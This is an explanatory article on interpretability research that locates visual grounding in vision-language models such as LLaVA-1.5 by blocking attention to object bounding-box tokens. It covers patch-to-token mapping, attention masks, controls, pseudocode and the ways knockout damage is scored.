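# Locating visual grounding in vision-language models by blocking attention to object regions

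## Vision-language models, object regions and attention

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It can caption a photograph, answer a question about it, or write the coordinates of a box around an object the user names. All of these tasks depend on visual grounding, which means linking words to the image regions they refer to. A correct answer does not prove that the model has made this link, since it may infer a dog from a leash and a park.

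Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, look for where visual grounding arises in a VLM. A VLM represents an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch. In one method, researchers select the vectors for patches inside an object's bounding box, block attention to them at chosen layers, and measure how much worse the model gets at naming, finding or reasoning about the object. The model most likely takes in information about the object at the layers where blocking reduces performance the most.

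### From picture to answer

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It is old and small by 2026 standards, but it has a simple layout of a vision encoder, followed by a projector and then a language model. In their survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) describe the same three-part layout in most current VLMs.

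LLaVA-1.5's software makes each image square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder then cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Published accounts differ on how the image becomes square. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) describes padding, while *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes cropping. The choice changes where an object falls on the grid, so anyone who matches a bounding box to patches has to check what the code does.

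The encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. It has 24 layers and turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch inside the encoder, so the output vector for the dog's ear holds some information about the garden, and the vectors for the grass may hold some about the dog.

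The projector, a two-layer network, then converts each of the 576 vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors. *X-LLaVA* (2024), a paper on a bilingual descendant of the model, gives the sizes as 576 × 1,024 before projection and 576 × 5,120 after it; the larger width is that of the 13-billion-parameter version. The projector outputs one vector for each input vector, so every patch has exactly one image token. These tokens are in the same space as word vectors but are not words. Neo and colleagues note that decoding them through the model's vocabulary at this point yields nothing meaningful.

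The language model receives a flat sequence, so the grid has to become a line. It does so row by row. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, write the rule as

$$i = rW + c,$$

where $r$ is the row, $c$ the column, $W$ the number of columns and $i$ the place in the sequence, all counted from zero. Suppose the dog fills rows 10 to 12 and columns 5 to 8. Its twelve tokens then sit at places 245–248, 269–272 and 293–296. A compact region of the picture becomes several short runs in the sequence, 24 places apart from start to start. The sequence itself does not mark where a row ends, and the model has to recover the two-dimensional layout from position information that the encoder added to the patches.

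In a typical prompt, the image tokens come first, followed by a question such as "What is the main object in the image?" and a marker that opens the model's turn. The model uses the vector at the last position of the prompt to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

Newer models complicate the match between patches and tokens. InternVL-3.5, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues compare with LLaVA-1.5, divides a large image into 448-pixel tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. It then merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, leaving 256 tokens per tile. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cap the number of tiles at six, so an image can take up 1,792 tokens, including those for the thumbnail. The dog then appears at least twice, once in the thumbnail and again in one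 or more tiles.

### How information moves between tokens

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna, a chat model that has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). At every layer each token has a vector, and the layer updates that vector by adding to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that a layer writes to and any later layer can read from. The information a layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it.

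The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and only attention carries information from one position to another. So information about the dog can influence the answer only if attention carries it out of the image positions.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out the form of attention that these models use in *Attention Is All You Need*. From each token's vector a layer computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the vector with three learned matrices. The query of one token and the key of another give a score, their dot product, and the score governs how much of the second token's value flows to the first. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the output is

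$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to one. The entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the weight with which token $r$ attends to token $c$.

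In the mask matrix $M$, an entry of zero leaves the score unchanged, and an entry of minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. For example, the softmax of a row with scores 2, 1 and 0 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding minus infinity to the first score changes the weights to 0 and about 0.73 and 0.27.

A layer performs this operation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. The heads work independently, so one may attend to the dog while another attends to punctuation, and they all add their results to the same residual stream.

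Language models use the mask to enforce causal order. All entries of $M$ above the diagonal are minus infinity, so a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *LearnPruner* (2026), a paper on discarding unneeded image tokens, notes that $M$ is zero throughout in the vision encoder. LLaVA-type models apply the causal rule to image tokens too, so in the language model a patch near the top of the picture cannot attend to one near the bottom. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) argues that this rule conflicts with the encoder, where patches exchange information freely.

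Under causal attention, image tokens cannot attend to the question because they precede it. The vectors at all 576 image positions are therefore the same at every layer whatever the question, whether the user asks about the dog's colour or the ball behind it. Anything that depends on the question has to happen at the text positions, when the question tokens or the last token of the prompt attend back to the image. The natural connections to block are therefore those from these text positions to the image.

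Information about the dog can also reach the last token indirectly. A word in the question may collect it in an early layer and pass it to the last token much later. Blocking the last token's attention to the dog at layer 20 doesn't remove a copy that another token made at layer 8 and that remains in the residual stream.

### Grounding, and two things that go by the name of a box

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit explain that visual grounding in older work meant finding the region of an image that matches a phrase describing exactly one thing in it. Their own definition also covers questions and instructions, so "which of these objects is used to cut items?" is a grounding problem even though it doesn't contain the word "knife". Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three abilities: precise localisation, which means recovering an object's boundaries; relational grounding, which means tying two objects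 to positions in the scene; and spatial reasoning, which turns those positions into relations such as "left of" or "behind". A model could in principle identify how two objects are related and still draw inaccurate boxes around them.

In the usual test of visual grounding, the model must give an object's bounding box. Some models write the corners as ordinary digits, for instance 142, 67, 298, 134. Others divide the image into bins and have a special vocabulary entry for each bin. LLaVA-1.5 uses digits. Its training mixture of 665,000 examples includes 48,000 from RefCOCO and 86,000 from Visual Genome, two datasets that pair regions with descriptions. In each exercise, the model was randomly asked either to describe a given region or to locate a described one, with the instruction "Provide the bounding box coordinate of the region this sentence describes."

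The model produces these coordinates as text at the end. They are distinct from the box tokens, which are the image tokens whose patches fall inside the object's annotated box or outline, and which enter the language model before the question. In a localisation experiment, the researcher uses the same human annotation to select the box tokens to block and to provide the true box for scoring the model's coordinates.

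The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $P$ and the true box $T$ share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}.$$

Suppose the true box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200) in pixels, and the model predicts a box of the right size but 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low, from (120, 110) to (220, 210). The boxes overlap in an area of 80 × 90 = 7,200 square pixels. Each box has an area of 10,000, so together they cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800, and the IoU is 7,200 / 12,800 ≈ 0.56. An error of less than one and a half patches therefore lowers the score by almost half. Researchers usually turn IoU into success or failure with a threshold. This prediction succeeds at 0.5 but fails at 0.7 and 0.9, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues also use.

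### Why researchers block attention and do not only look at it

Mapping attention weights is easier than blocking attention. One can arrange the weights that the last prompt token gives to the 576 image tokens in a 24 by 24 grid and overlay it on the photograph as a heat map. High weights over a dog suggest that the model used that region, but they do not prove it.

The conclusion does not follow because a weight in the formula determines only how much of a value vector a head copies, not what the vector contains or what later layers do with it. Elhage and colleagues show algebraically that a head's query and key matrices determine where it reads from, while separate matrices determine what it moves. A head may put most of its weight on the dog and copy a vector close to zero, or one that a later layer cancels. Since the weights in a row must sum to one, a head has to assign them even when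 there is nothing useful to copy. Conversely, a small weight on a large value vector may decide the answer. A high weight on the dog's patches also doesn't prove that the head copied anything about the dog, because the encoder has already mixed so much information between patches.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* that researchers often presume the heads with the highest weights on the image are the ones that transfer its content. Testing this requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change one part of the computation, leave the rest alone, run the model again and compare the outputs. If the answer gets worse when a connection is removed, the model was relying on that connection, at least in that run. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another head may supply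 the same information.

The intervention, attention knockout, comes from work on text. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model completes a sentence like "Beats Music is owned by" with the right company. They took the idea of a knockout from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does. For each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they selected about 1,200 such sentences that the model completed correctly. They then blocked the last token from attending to the tokens of the subject, "Beats Music", in several consecutive layers, and measured how much the probability of the correct word changed.

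The intervention needs no retraining and no new machinery, because the mask is already there. To stop token $r$ from attending to token $c$ in layer $\ell + 1$, Geva and colleagues set

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j.$$

They distinguished knockout from causal tracing, an earlier method in which researchers corrupt the input and restore single internal vectors to see which ones bring the answer back. They argued that researchers can use causal tracing to look for where information is located and knockout to look for where it travels.

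A year later, Neo and colleagues, including Geva, applied the method to LLaVA-1.5 to test whether the language model takes information about an object directly from the tokens at the object's location or first gathers it elsewhere. They used the dog's image tokens in place of the subject tokens and kept the last token of the prompt in its original role.

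## How attention to a bounding box is blocked

A box knockout is an attention knockout that blocks attention to the box tokens, the image tokens that correspond to an object's bounding box. A researcher converts the annotated box into a list of image tokens, chooses which other tokens can no longer attend to them, and edits the attention mask in selected layers and heads. Published experiments differ at every step, so two papers that both block attention to an object may have removed quite different connections.

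### Turning the box into tokens

Annotators draw boxes in the pixel coordinates of the original photograph, but the tokens come from the resized square, so the box needs the same resizing as the image. For example, if the software pads a 640 by 480 photograph with 80-pixel strips above and below and then shrinks it to 336 by 336, the pixel 130 across and 110 down moves to about (68, 100), in row 7 and column 4 of the grid. If the software instead cuts 80 pixels off the left and right sides before shrinking the photograph, the same pixel moves to (35, 77), in row 5 and column 2. Code that assumes the wrong method can miss a small object entirely.

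Patch edges lie at multiples of 14 pixels, and the edges of a box seldom line up with them, so the researcher needs a rule for patches that are only partly inside the box. Suppose that, after resizing, the box runs from (100, 60) to (180, 200).

| Rule | Columns | Rows | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch lies fully inside the box | 8–11 | 5–13 | 36 |
| Patch overlaps the box | 7–12 | 4–14 | 66 |
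| Overlap plus one ring of neighbours | 6–13 | 3–15 | 104 |

The 36 patches that lie fully inside the box cover 63 per cent of its area and leave a rim unblocked on all four sides. A model that has to output the corner coordinates of the box may well rely on that rim, so blocking only these patches can understate how much the model depends on the object. This rule also fails for small objects, because a box 26 pixels wide may not contain a whole patch. The 66 overlapping patches cover the whole box but also a strip of background around it.

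Researchers use both rules. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that take video, counts a patch only if it lies fully inside the box. Schaumlöffel and colleagues count every patch that shares at least one pixel with the object's segmentation mask, which traces the object's outline. Using a mask instead of a box makes a large difference for some shapes. A box around a pair of skis lying diagonally is mostly snow, and a box around a horse may include the rider's legs, so blocking it would hide part of the rider too. A mask avoids most of this, although patches on the outline still contain some of the object's surroundings.

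For questions about several objects, the list can combine several boxes. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs with annotated objects. They divided the image tokens into those for the objects the question mentions and the rest, and blocked attention to each group in turn.

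Many researchers also repeat the experiment with one or two rings of neighbouring tokens added. *CircuitProbe* gives two reasons: the box and patches don't match exactly, and information about the object may have spilled into its surroundings. A ring enlarges a small object proportionally far more than a large one. In the worked example, one ring raises the count by a little over half, from 66 tokens to 104. The objects that Neo and colleagues studied covered 12.6 tokens on average, which rose to 33.4 with one ring and 60 with two, so most of the blocked tokens were outside the object. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also remove rings, so that they block only the object's interior.

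The last part of the conversion is the place in the sequence. The rule from the previous section counts from the start of the image, but a system prompt usually comes before it. If $s$ tokens precede the image, the token for row $r$ and column $c$ sits at

$$i = s + 24r + c.$$

Code that doesn't account for a 35-token system prompt will block a region one row too high and eleven columns too far left. It will still run without an error and produce a small, plausible drop.

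### Merged patches, tiles and thumbnails

InternVL-3.5 merges two-by-two blocks, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels of a 448-pixel view. The border rule matters more with these larger squares. A box with the same coordinates as in the table overlaps 24 of them and fully contains only 8, a ratio of three to one, compared with less than two to one on LLaVA-1.5's finer grid.

Tiles add a second complication, because an object can cross the boundaries between them. Suppose the software enlarges a picture to 1,344 by 896 pixels, cuts it into two rows of three tiles, and the object's box runs from (400, 300) to (600, 500). Four tiles meet at (448, 448), inside the box, so the object appears in all four and takes up 64 tokens in total by the overlap rule. It takes up another 16 tokens in the thumbnail, which is the whole picture shrunk to 448 by 448 pixels.

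The researcher has to block all 80 tokens. If only the 64 in the tiles are blocked, the model can still attend to a coarse copy of the object in the thumbnail, and the result will understate the object's importance. Schaumlöffel and colleagues map the object into both views for this reason, and they found that removing it from one view did much less damage than removing it from both.

The token lists can be long. LLaVA-1.6, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, adjusts its resolution to the image. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of about 2,022 image tokens per example in its 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 11 question tokens. Each video frame has its own grid, so the researcher needs the object's box in every frame that shows it. The object sets in *CircuitProbe* averaged 354 tokens.

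### Choosing which tokens to cut off from the box

The box tokens correspond to columns of the attention mask, and the tokens blocked from attending to them correspond to rows. The choice of rows determines which information path the experiment tests.

Neo and colleagues blocked attention from only the last token of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues blocked it from the question tokens to test whether information about the object reaches those tokens first. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) describes blocking attention from the question tokens to the entire image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. *What's in the Image?* (2024) compares the effects of blocking attention to the image from the question tokens, the generated tokens, or both. *From Vision to Language* (2026) extends the approach to video models by dividing the input sequence into meaningful regions and blocking attention from the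 prompt's text tokens to the visual tokens.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked the widest set of text tokens, preventing every token after the image from attending to the bounding box. A figure caption in their paper describes the blocked rows as image tokens, but the method text and the supplement both describe them as the tokens after the image.

Researchers can also block attention between image tokens. Neo and colleagues stopped the bottom row of image tokens from attending to the object, to test a proposal that the model gathers a summary of the picture in that row. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) stopped every image token, in every layer, from attending to any patch that a classifier had assigned to one class, such as sky. The patches in that class could not attend to each other or to themselves, but they could still attend to the rest of the picture.

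| Tokens cut off from the box | How the object can still affect the answer |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Question tokens pass it on; later answer tokens attend to the box themselves |
| Question tokens | The last prompt token and the answer tokens attend to the box themselves |
| Generated answer tokens | Prompt tokens collected it earlier |
| All tokens after the image | Image tokens outside the box pass it on |
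| Image tokens outside the box | Text tokens attend to the box themselves |

The last prompt token produces only the first token of the output. That may be the whole answer when the answer is one word, such as "dog", but coordinates such as 142, 67, 298, 134 take many tokens, and the model computes each later one at a new position. If only the last prompt token is blocked from attending to the object, all these later positions still have full access to it. A localisation experiment therefore has to extend the block to each answer token as the model generates it.

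Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, divide the text more finely, into the question, the marker that opens the model's turn, and the generated tokens. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger and newer VLM, to count objects, and blocked attention to the whole image from one group at a time. When the model answered directly, blocking the question tokens reduced accuracy, while blocking either of the other groups caused no observed loss. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking the marker and the generated tokens did reduce accuracy. An experimenter who blocked only these two groups and tested only direct answers would have wrongly concluded that their attention to the image was unimportant.

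Papers also use "source" and "target" in opposite senses. Geva and colleagues call the attending token the source, while Zhang and colleagues use that word for the token that supplies the information. The formula Zhang and colleagues print swaps the rows and columns needed for the procedure they describe. Taken literally, it stops image tokens from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents, so anyone who copied it would see no drop anywhere.

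### Choosing the layers and heads

Researchers can block attention in a single layer, in a window of layers, in every layer from some point onward, or in all layers. Schaumlöffel and colleagues mainly use windows of four layers, and the window's size affects how large a drop they can expect. *What's in the Image?* and Osaka and colleagues block attention from a chosen layer through the last one. Blocking a window tests whether the model can work without the connection for a few layers, while blocking through the last layer tests whether the model still depends on the connection after a certain depth.

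Comparing two papers requires checking how each numbers its layers, because a peak at "layer 12" in one may be one layer off from a peak at "layer 12" in the other. Osaka and colleagues number layers from one in their diagram and from zero in their definitions. The formula of Geva and colleagues places the block in layer $\ell + 1$ because $\ell$ refers to the vectors entering that layer.

Most box knockouts block all heads in the chosen layers. Since each head has its own scores, a researcher can also block the box for a single head. This works even in models where several heads share keys and values to save memory, such as the Llama 3 model that Zhang and colleagues include, because the mask changes only that head's scores. Deleting a shared key would hide the box from every head in the group. Some software passes a single mask to all heads, and some fast attention routines accept only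 a causal mask, so blocking individual heads may require a slower implementation.

### Adding minus infinity, and what happens to the other weights

After choosing the rows, columns, layers and heads, the researcher adds minus infinity to the selected scores before the softmax. This sets the blocked weights to zero and increases the others. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that this renormalisation happens automatically.

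Suppose the last token gives 0.30 of its attention to the box, 0.20 to other image tokens and 0.50 to text. After the block, the remaining 0.70 has to fill the whole row, so the weights become

$$0, \qquad \frac{0.20}{0.70} \approx 0.286, \qquad \frac{0.50}{0.70} \approx 0.714.$$

Everything outside the box now has 43 per cent more weight than before. In general, if the box had total weight $\beta$, the block divides every other weight by $1 - \beta$. Let $\bar v_B$ be the attention-weighted average of the value vectors in the box, and $\bar v_R$ the same average over the rest. Before the block the head's weighted sum is $\beta \bar v_B + (1-\beta)\bar v_R$, and afterwards it is $\bar v_R$. The change is

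$$-\beta \bar v_B + \beta \bar v_R.$$

The term $-\beta \bar v_B$ is the evidence that the model loses, and $+\beta \bar v_R$ comes from the extra weight on everything else. A fall in accuracy reflects both effects. Suppose one component of the vector averages 4 in the box, 1 on the other image tokens and 0.4 on the text. The head's output for that component falls from 1.60 to 0.57, because losing the box subtracts 1.20 and the extra weight elsewhere adds 0.17.

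The extra weight on the remaining tokens is small here, but it can be large. If a head gives 95 per cent of its attention to the box, blocking the box multiplies the head's other weights by 20, which greatly amplifies tokens it had almost ignored. The model may then fail because of this amplification rather than the loss of information from the box.

A matched random control, which blocks the same number of randomly chosen tokens, doesn't fully settle this because it doesn't match the amount of attention that the block moves. In the example, 66 random tokens from the 510 image tokens outside the box would hold only about 0.026 of the attention, and blocking them would raise the other weights by less than 3 per cent. A stricter control would choose tokens with the same total attention weight as the box.

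One could also set the box's weights to zero after the softmax and leave the others at 0.20 and 0.50. This removes the box's contribution, but the row then sums to 0.70, which never happens in the model's normal operation. Geva and colleagues describe their method as zeroing out attention edges, but it does renormalise the remaining weights because it sets the blocked scores to their lowest value before the softmax.

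In short pseudocode for LLaVA-1.5, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
# 1. Box to tokens (box in pixels of the 336 x 336 input)
box = empty set
for r in 0..23, c in 0..23:
    patch = x from 14c to 14c+14, y from 14r to 14r+14
    if patch overlaps box_in_pixels:      # or: lies fully inside it
        add s + 24r + c to box            # s = tokens before the image
# optional: add neighbouring patches, one ring at a time

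# 2. and 3. Choose rows, layers and heads
rows   = places of the tokens to cut off from the box
layers = for example {12, 13, 14, 15}
heads  = all heads, or only some

# 4. Inside the attention step of every layer and head
S = Q K^T / sqrt(d_k) + causal_mask
if layer in layers and head in heads:
    S[rows, box] = -infinity
A = softmax of each row of S
output = A V
# when generating: add each new token to rows if answers are blocked
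```

A few tests catch most mistakes. With an empty box list, the model's output must match the unmodified model's. With the real list, the weights in the blocked cells must be zero and each row must still sum to one. The most telling test stops every token after the image from attending to any image token in any layer. No information from the image can then reach the text, so if replacing the photograph with another that produces the same number of tokens changes the answer, the mask is failing to block some attention.

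The code must also leave at least one permitted column unblocked in each row, or the softmax divides zero by zero. This can happen when the code blocks image tokens from attending to both the box and themselves, but a system prompt before the image prevents it.

### How information gets around the block

Even with a correctly built mask, information about the object can still reach the answer, most simply through other layers. Information copied to other tokens before the blocked window stays in their residual streams, and tokens can attend to the object again after the window ends. A small drop from blocking one window may therefore mean that the model already has the information or can get it later. Blocking all layers prevents this, but it doesn't show where in the network the model uses the object.

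Information about the object can also reach the question through other image tokens. The vision encoder has already mixed information between image tokens, and no mask in the language model can undo that. The language model can mix them further, but its causal order prevents any token from attending to later ones. In the worked example, the first of the 66 box tokens is at position 103 in the image and the last is at position 348, counting from zero. The 103 image tokens before the first box token can never attend to the box. The other 407 tokens outside the box come after its first token, and 227 of them come after its last. All 407 can copy information from the object and pass it to the question, even if the text is blocked from attending to the box in every layer.

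To close this route inside the language model, the researcher can add the image tokens outside the box to the blocked rows. Wu and colleagues write the corresponding rule as

$$A_{t \leftarrow s}^{(\ell)} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for all } t \in I,\ s \in B,$$

where $A_{t \leftarrow s}^{(\ell)}$ is the score with which token $t$ attends to token $s$ in layer $\ell$, $I$ is the set of all image tokens and $B$ the set to hide. The price is that the vectors of hundreds of other image tokens also change. If performance falls, the cause may be a poorer picture of the whole scene, and not only the loss of the object.

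Stored keys and values are the third route. A language model keeps the keys and values of tokens it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. If the block begins when the model starts to write, the question tokens have already been through every layer with full access to the object, and the answer tokens can attend to their stored keys and values. Osaka and colleagues keep such stored states on purpose, since they want to know when the model still needs direct access to the image. In their two-turn conversations, the image and a first question go through the model unblocked. Even when they block the second question from attending to the image in all layers, the first turn's stored states still contain information from the image.

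In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and blocked attention either while the model read the prompt or while it generated the actions. On one set of simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 75.5 per cent of 200 attempts without blocking. It still succeeded in 44 per cent when the action tokens were blocked from attending to the image in all layers, but it never succeeded when attention between image and text was blocked while it read the prompt. The text tokens had probably taken in much of the visual information before the first action, although blocking attention during reading may also disrupt the processing of the instruction.

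Osaka and colleagues point out that, because of such routes, no drop in performance doesn't mean that the image information is absent or unused. Performance may also stay the same because changes in individual answers cancel out. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* explains that a drop measures how much worse the model becomes without a path, but does not establish that the model uses the path in normal operation.

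### Blocking a head's view and removing the head

Blocking one head's attention to the box is a narrow intervention that is easily confused with switching the head off. Researchers use three operations on heads.

- **Edge blocking** sets selected scores to minus infinity. The head keeps working, but the chosen tokens can't use it to attend to the box.
- **Zeroing** replaces the head's entire output with zeros. It removes whatever the head contributed from the box, from the rest of the image and from the text.
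- **Mean ablation** replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. It removes what is specific to this image and question but keeps the head's usual contribution.

In the numerical example, the head's original result was 1.60. Edge blocking changes it to 0.57, zeroing changes it to 0, and mean ablation changes it to the head's average over many other images, say 0.90. Only edge blocking would let an experimenter attribute the effect to the head's attention to the box. Zeroing a head that mainly carries information about the answer's format, for example, may ruin the coordinates even if the head never attends to the object.

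Zeroing also produces an output that later layers may never receive in normal operation, so part of the damage can come from the zero being unfamiliar to them. Mean ablation reduces that problem but requires choosing which inputs to average over. If most of them show dogs, the average will carry some information about dogs.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues use edge blocking to compare layers and zeroing to compare heads, so their two sets of results don't measure the same thing. Researchers can also zero a larger part of the model. Geva and colleagues zeroed the whole output of either the attention part or the feed-forward part at a single token position for ten layers in a row. Zhang and colleagues did the same at the question positions for nine layers. Zeroing a whole output shows which part of a layer builds up the vectors at those positions, but not which other tokens the information came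 from.

Mean ablation can also be applied to tokens. Neo and colleagues replaced the object's tokens at the language model's input with an average image token, computed from 50,000 photographs. They used an average instead of zeros to keep the replacement at a normal length, because image tokens are typically much longer vectors than text tokens. The rest of the model can still attend to these positions, but they now contain a generic patch. A box knockout leaves the object's vectors intact and prevents the chosen tokens from attending to them.

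## How the damage is scored: peak degradation, mean knockout and their errors

A box knockout produces two outputs for every question, one from the intact model and one from the model with the block in place. The researcher scores both, averages the difference over all questions, and repeats this with the block at other layers to get a curve of damage against depth. To compare two models or tasks, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number, such as its peak or mean. The choice of score and summary can each change the conclusion.

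### Scoring a single answer

The simplest score is exact match, which counts each answer as right or wrong and so detects damage only when the answer changes. Suppose blocking attention to the dog in an image lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises that of "cat" to 0.4. The model still answers "dog", so accuracy stays the same, although the lead over "cat" has shrunk from at least 0.8 to 0.1.

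Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, found a case of this kind with questions about which quarter of a picture contains an object. They pushed the model's internal vector at the object's name towards a different quarter and counted how often the model switched to the matching answer letter. They used a random push of the same size as the baseline. When they prompted InternVL3-8B to think step by step, the targeted push caused no more switches than the random one, but it raised the matching letter's logit (the score that the softmax turns into a probability) by 0.421 more.

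The result also depends on where in the output the researcher reads the answer. Those counts come from the first token after the prompt. When Wang and Xu let the models write 128 tokens, pushes of this kind lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models whose first-token answers had hardly changed under the step-by-step prompt. In Janus-Pro-7B, by contrast, under a prompt to describe where the object is, the push caused 40 percentage points more first-token switches than the random push but didn't change the accuracy of the finished answers.

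In multiple-choice tests, exact match also rewards answering habits. A model that always picks A scores about 25 per cent on four-way questions without using the picture. To guard against this, *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the options in every possible order and counts a question as solved only if the model answers every order correctly, which takes 24 correct answers when there are four options. This removes most lucky guesses but magnifies small changes in accuracy. If the model's answers to different orders are independent, lowering the probability of a correct answer on each order from 0.99 to 0.97 reduces the share of questions solved from 79 to 48 per cent.

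Ma and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct answer, which can fall much less than the strict score. They selected 55 extreme cases in which a model always chose correctly between two spatial words, such as "left" and "right", but failed when the options included a third word, such as "behind". In these cases, the strict score fell by 97.8 points on average, to almost zero, while the mean probability of the correct answer fell from 0.828 to 0.297.

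Answer probability is therefore the more sensitive score for a knockout experiment. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais et al., 2026) uses it to study models that process video with sound. One weakness is that drops of the same size don't always have the same effect on the answer. On a four-way question, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the answer unchanged, but a fall from 0.55 to 0.20 must change it, because some other option then has a higher probability. In open questions, the score also depends on the exact word. If the block makes the model output "puppy" instead of "dog", the probability of "dog" falls sharply even though the model still recognises the animal.

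The usual score for localisation is IoU success, the share of predicted boxes whose IoU reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in IoU from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no damage, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a complete failure. Mean IoU avoids the threshold, but ten slightly worse boxes can lower it as much as one lost object. Both scores treat an unreadable answer as a bad box. If a knockout makes the model write a sentence instead of four coordinates, the IoU is zero, even if the model still has the information about where the object is. Shi and colleagues warn about confusing format failures with grounding failures in models retrained to control robots. The "IoU" they report measures the overlap between the most attended patches and the object, not the accuracy of predicted boxes.

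Perplexity is a common score for longer outputs such as captions. It measures how improbable a reference text is under the model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\ \text{image, question})\right),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the reference. Lower is better. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, it dilutes damage to the few that name the object. Take the caption "a brown dog lies on the grass by the gate", with one token per word, and suppose the block makes "dog" ten times less likely and leaves the other nine words alone. Perplexity rises by a factor of $10^{1/10}$, or 26 per cent. It would rise by the same amount if every word became 21 per cent less likely, which would suggest general disruption and not the loss of the dog.

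Perplexity is even less suitable for coordinates. If the reference begins with 142 and the model now strongly favours 143, perplexity may rise sharply while the IoU barely changes. The calculation also gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so the model already has the true top-left corner when it predicts the bottom-right one. This can hide damage that would ruin a box the model generated on its own.

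### Absolute and relative drops

Let $s_0$ be the intact model's score and $s_\ell$ its score with the block at layer $\ell$, for a score where higher is better. The drop can be absolute or relative:

$$D_\ell^{\text{abs}} = s_0 - s_\ell, \qquad D_\ell^{\text{rel}} = \frac{s_0 - s_\ell}{s_0}.$$

Suharitdamrong and colleagues use the relative version with the opposite sign, $\Delta p = (p_{\text{knockout}} - p_{\text{base}})/p_{\text{base}}$, so damage appears as a negative value in their curves.

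The two versions can rank the same results differently. Shi and colleagues ran the OpenVLA experiment from the previous section on four sets of simulated tasks. The table shows success rates before and after they blocked the action tokens from attending to the image in all layers.

| Task set | Intact | Blocked | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 58.0% | 1.0% | 57.0 | 98% |
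| Goal | 74.5% | 16.0% | 58.5 | 79% |
| Object | 74.0% | 32.5% | 41.5 | 56% |
| Spatial | 75.5% | 44.0% | 31.5 | 42% |

The Goal tasks had the largest absolute drop in success, but LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, had the largest relative drop, which left almost no successes. Success can't fall below zero, and this floor distorts absolute drops whenever a model reaches it. For example, blocking the image while OpenVLA processed the prompt reduced success to zero on all four sets, so each absolute drop equaled the starting score.

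On multiple-choice questions, relative drops are misleading too, because a model can score above zero by guessing. Suppose one model falls from 85 to 55 per cent on four-way questions and another falls from 45 to 35. The absolute drops are 30 and 10 points, and the relative drops are 35 and 22 per cent. But guessing gives 25 per cent, so each model has lost half of what it scored above chance. When a model's baseline is near chance, as LLaVA-1.5-7B's is on some tasks, there is little drop to measure.

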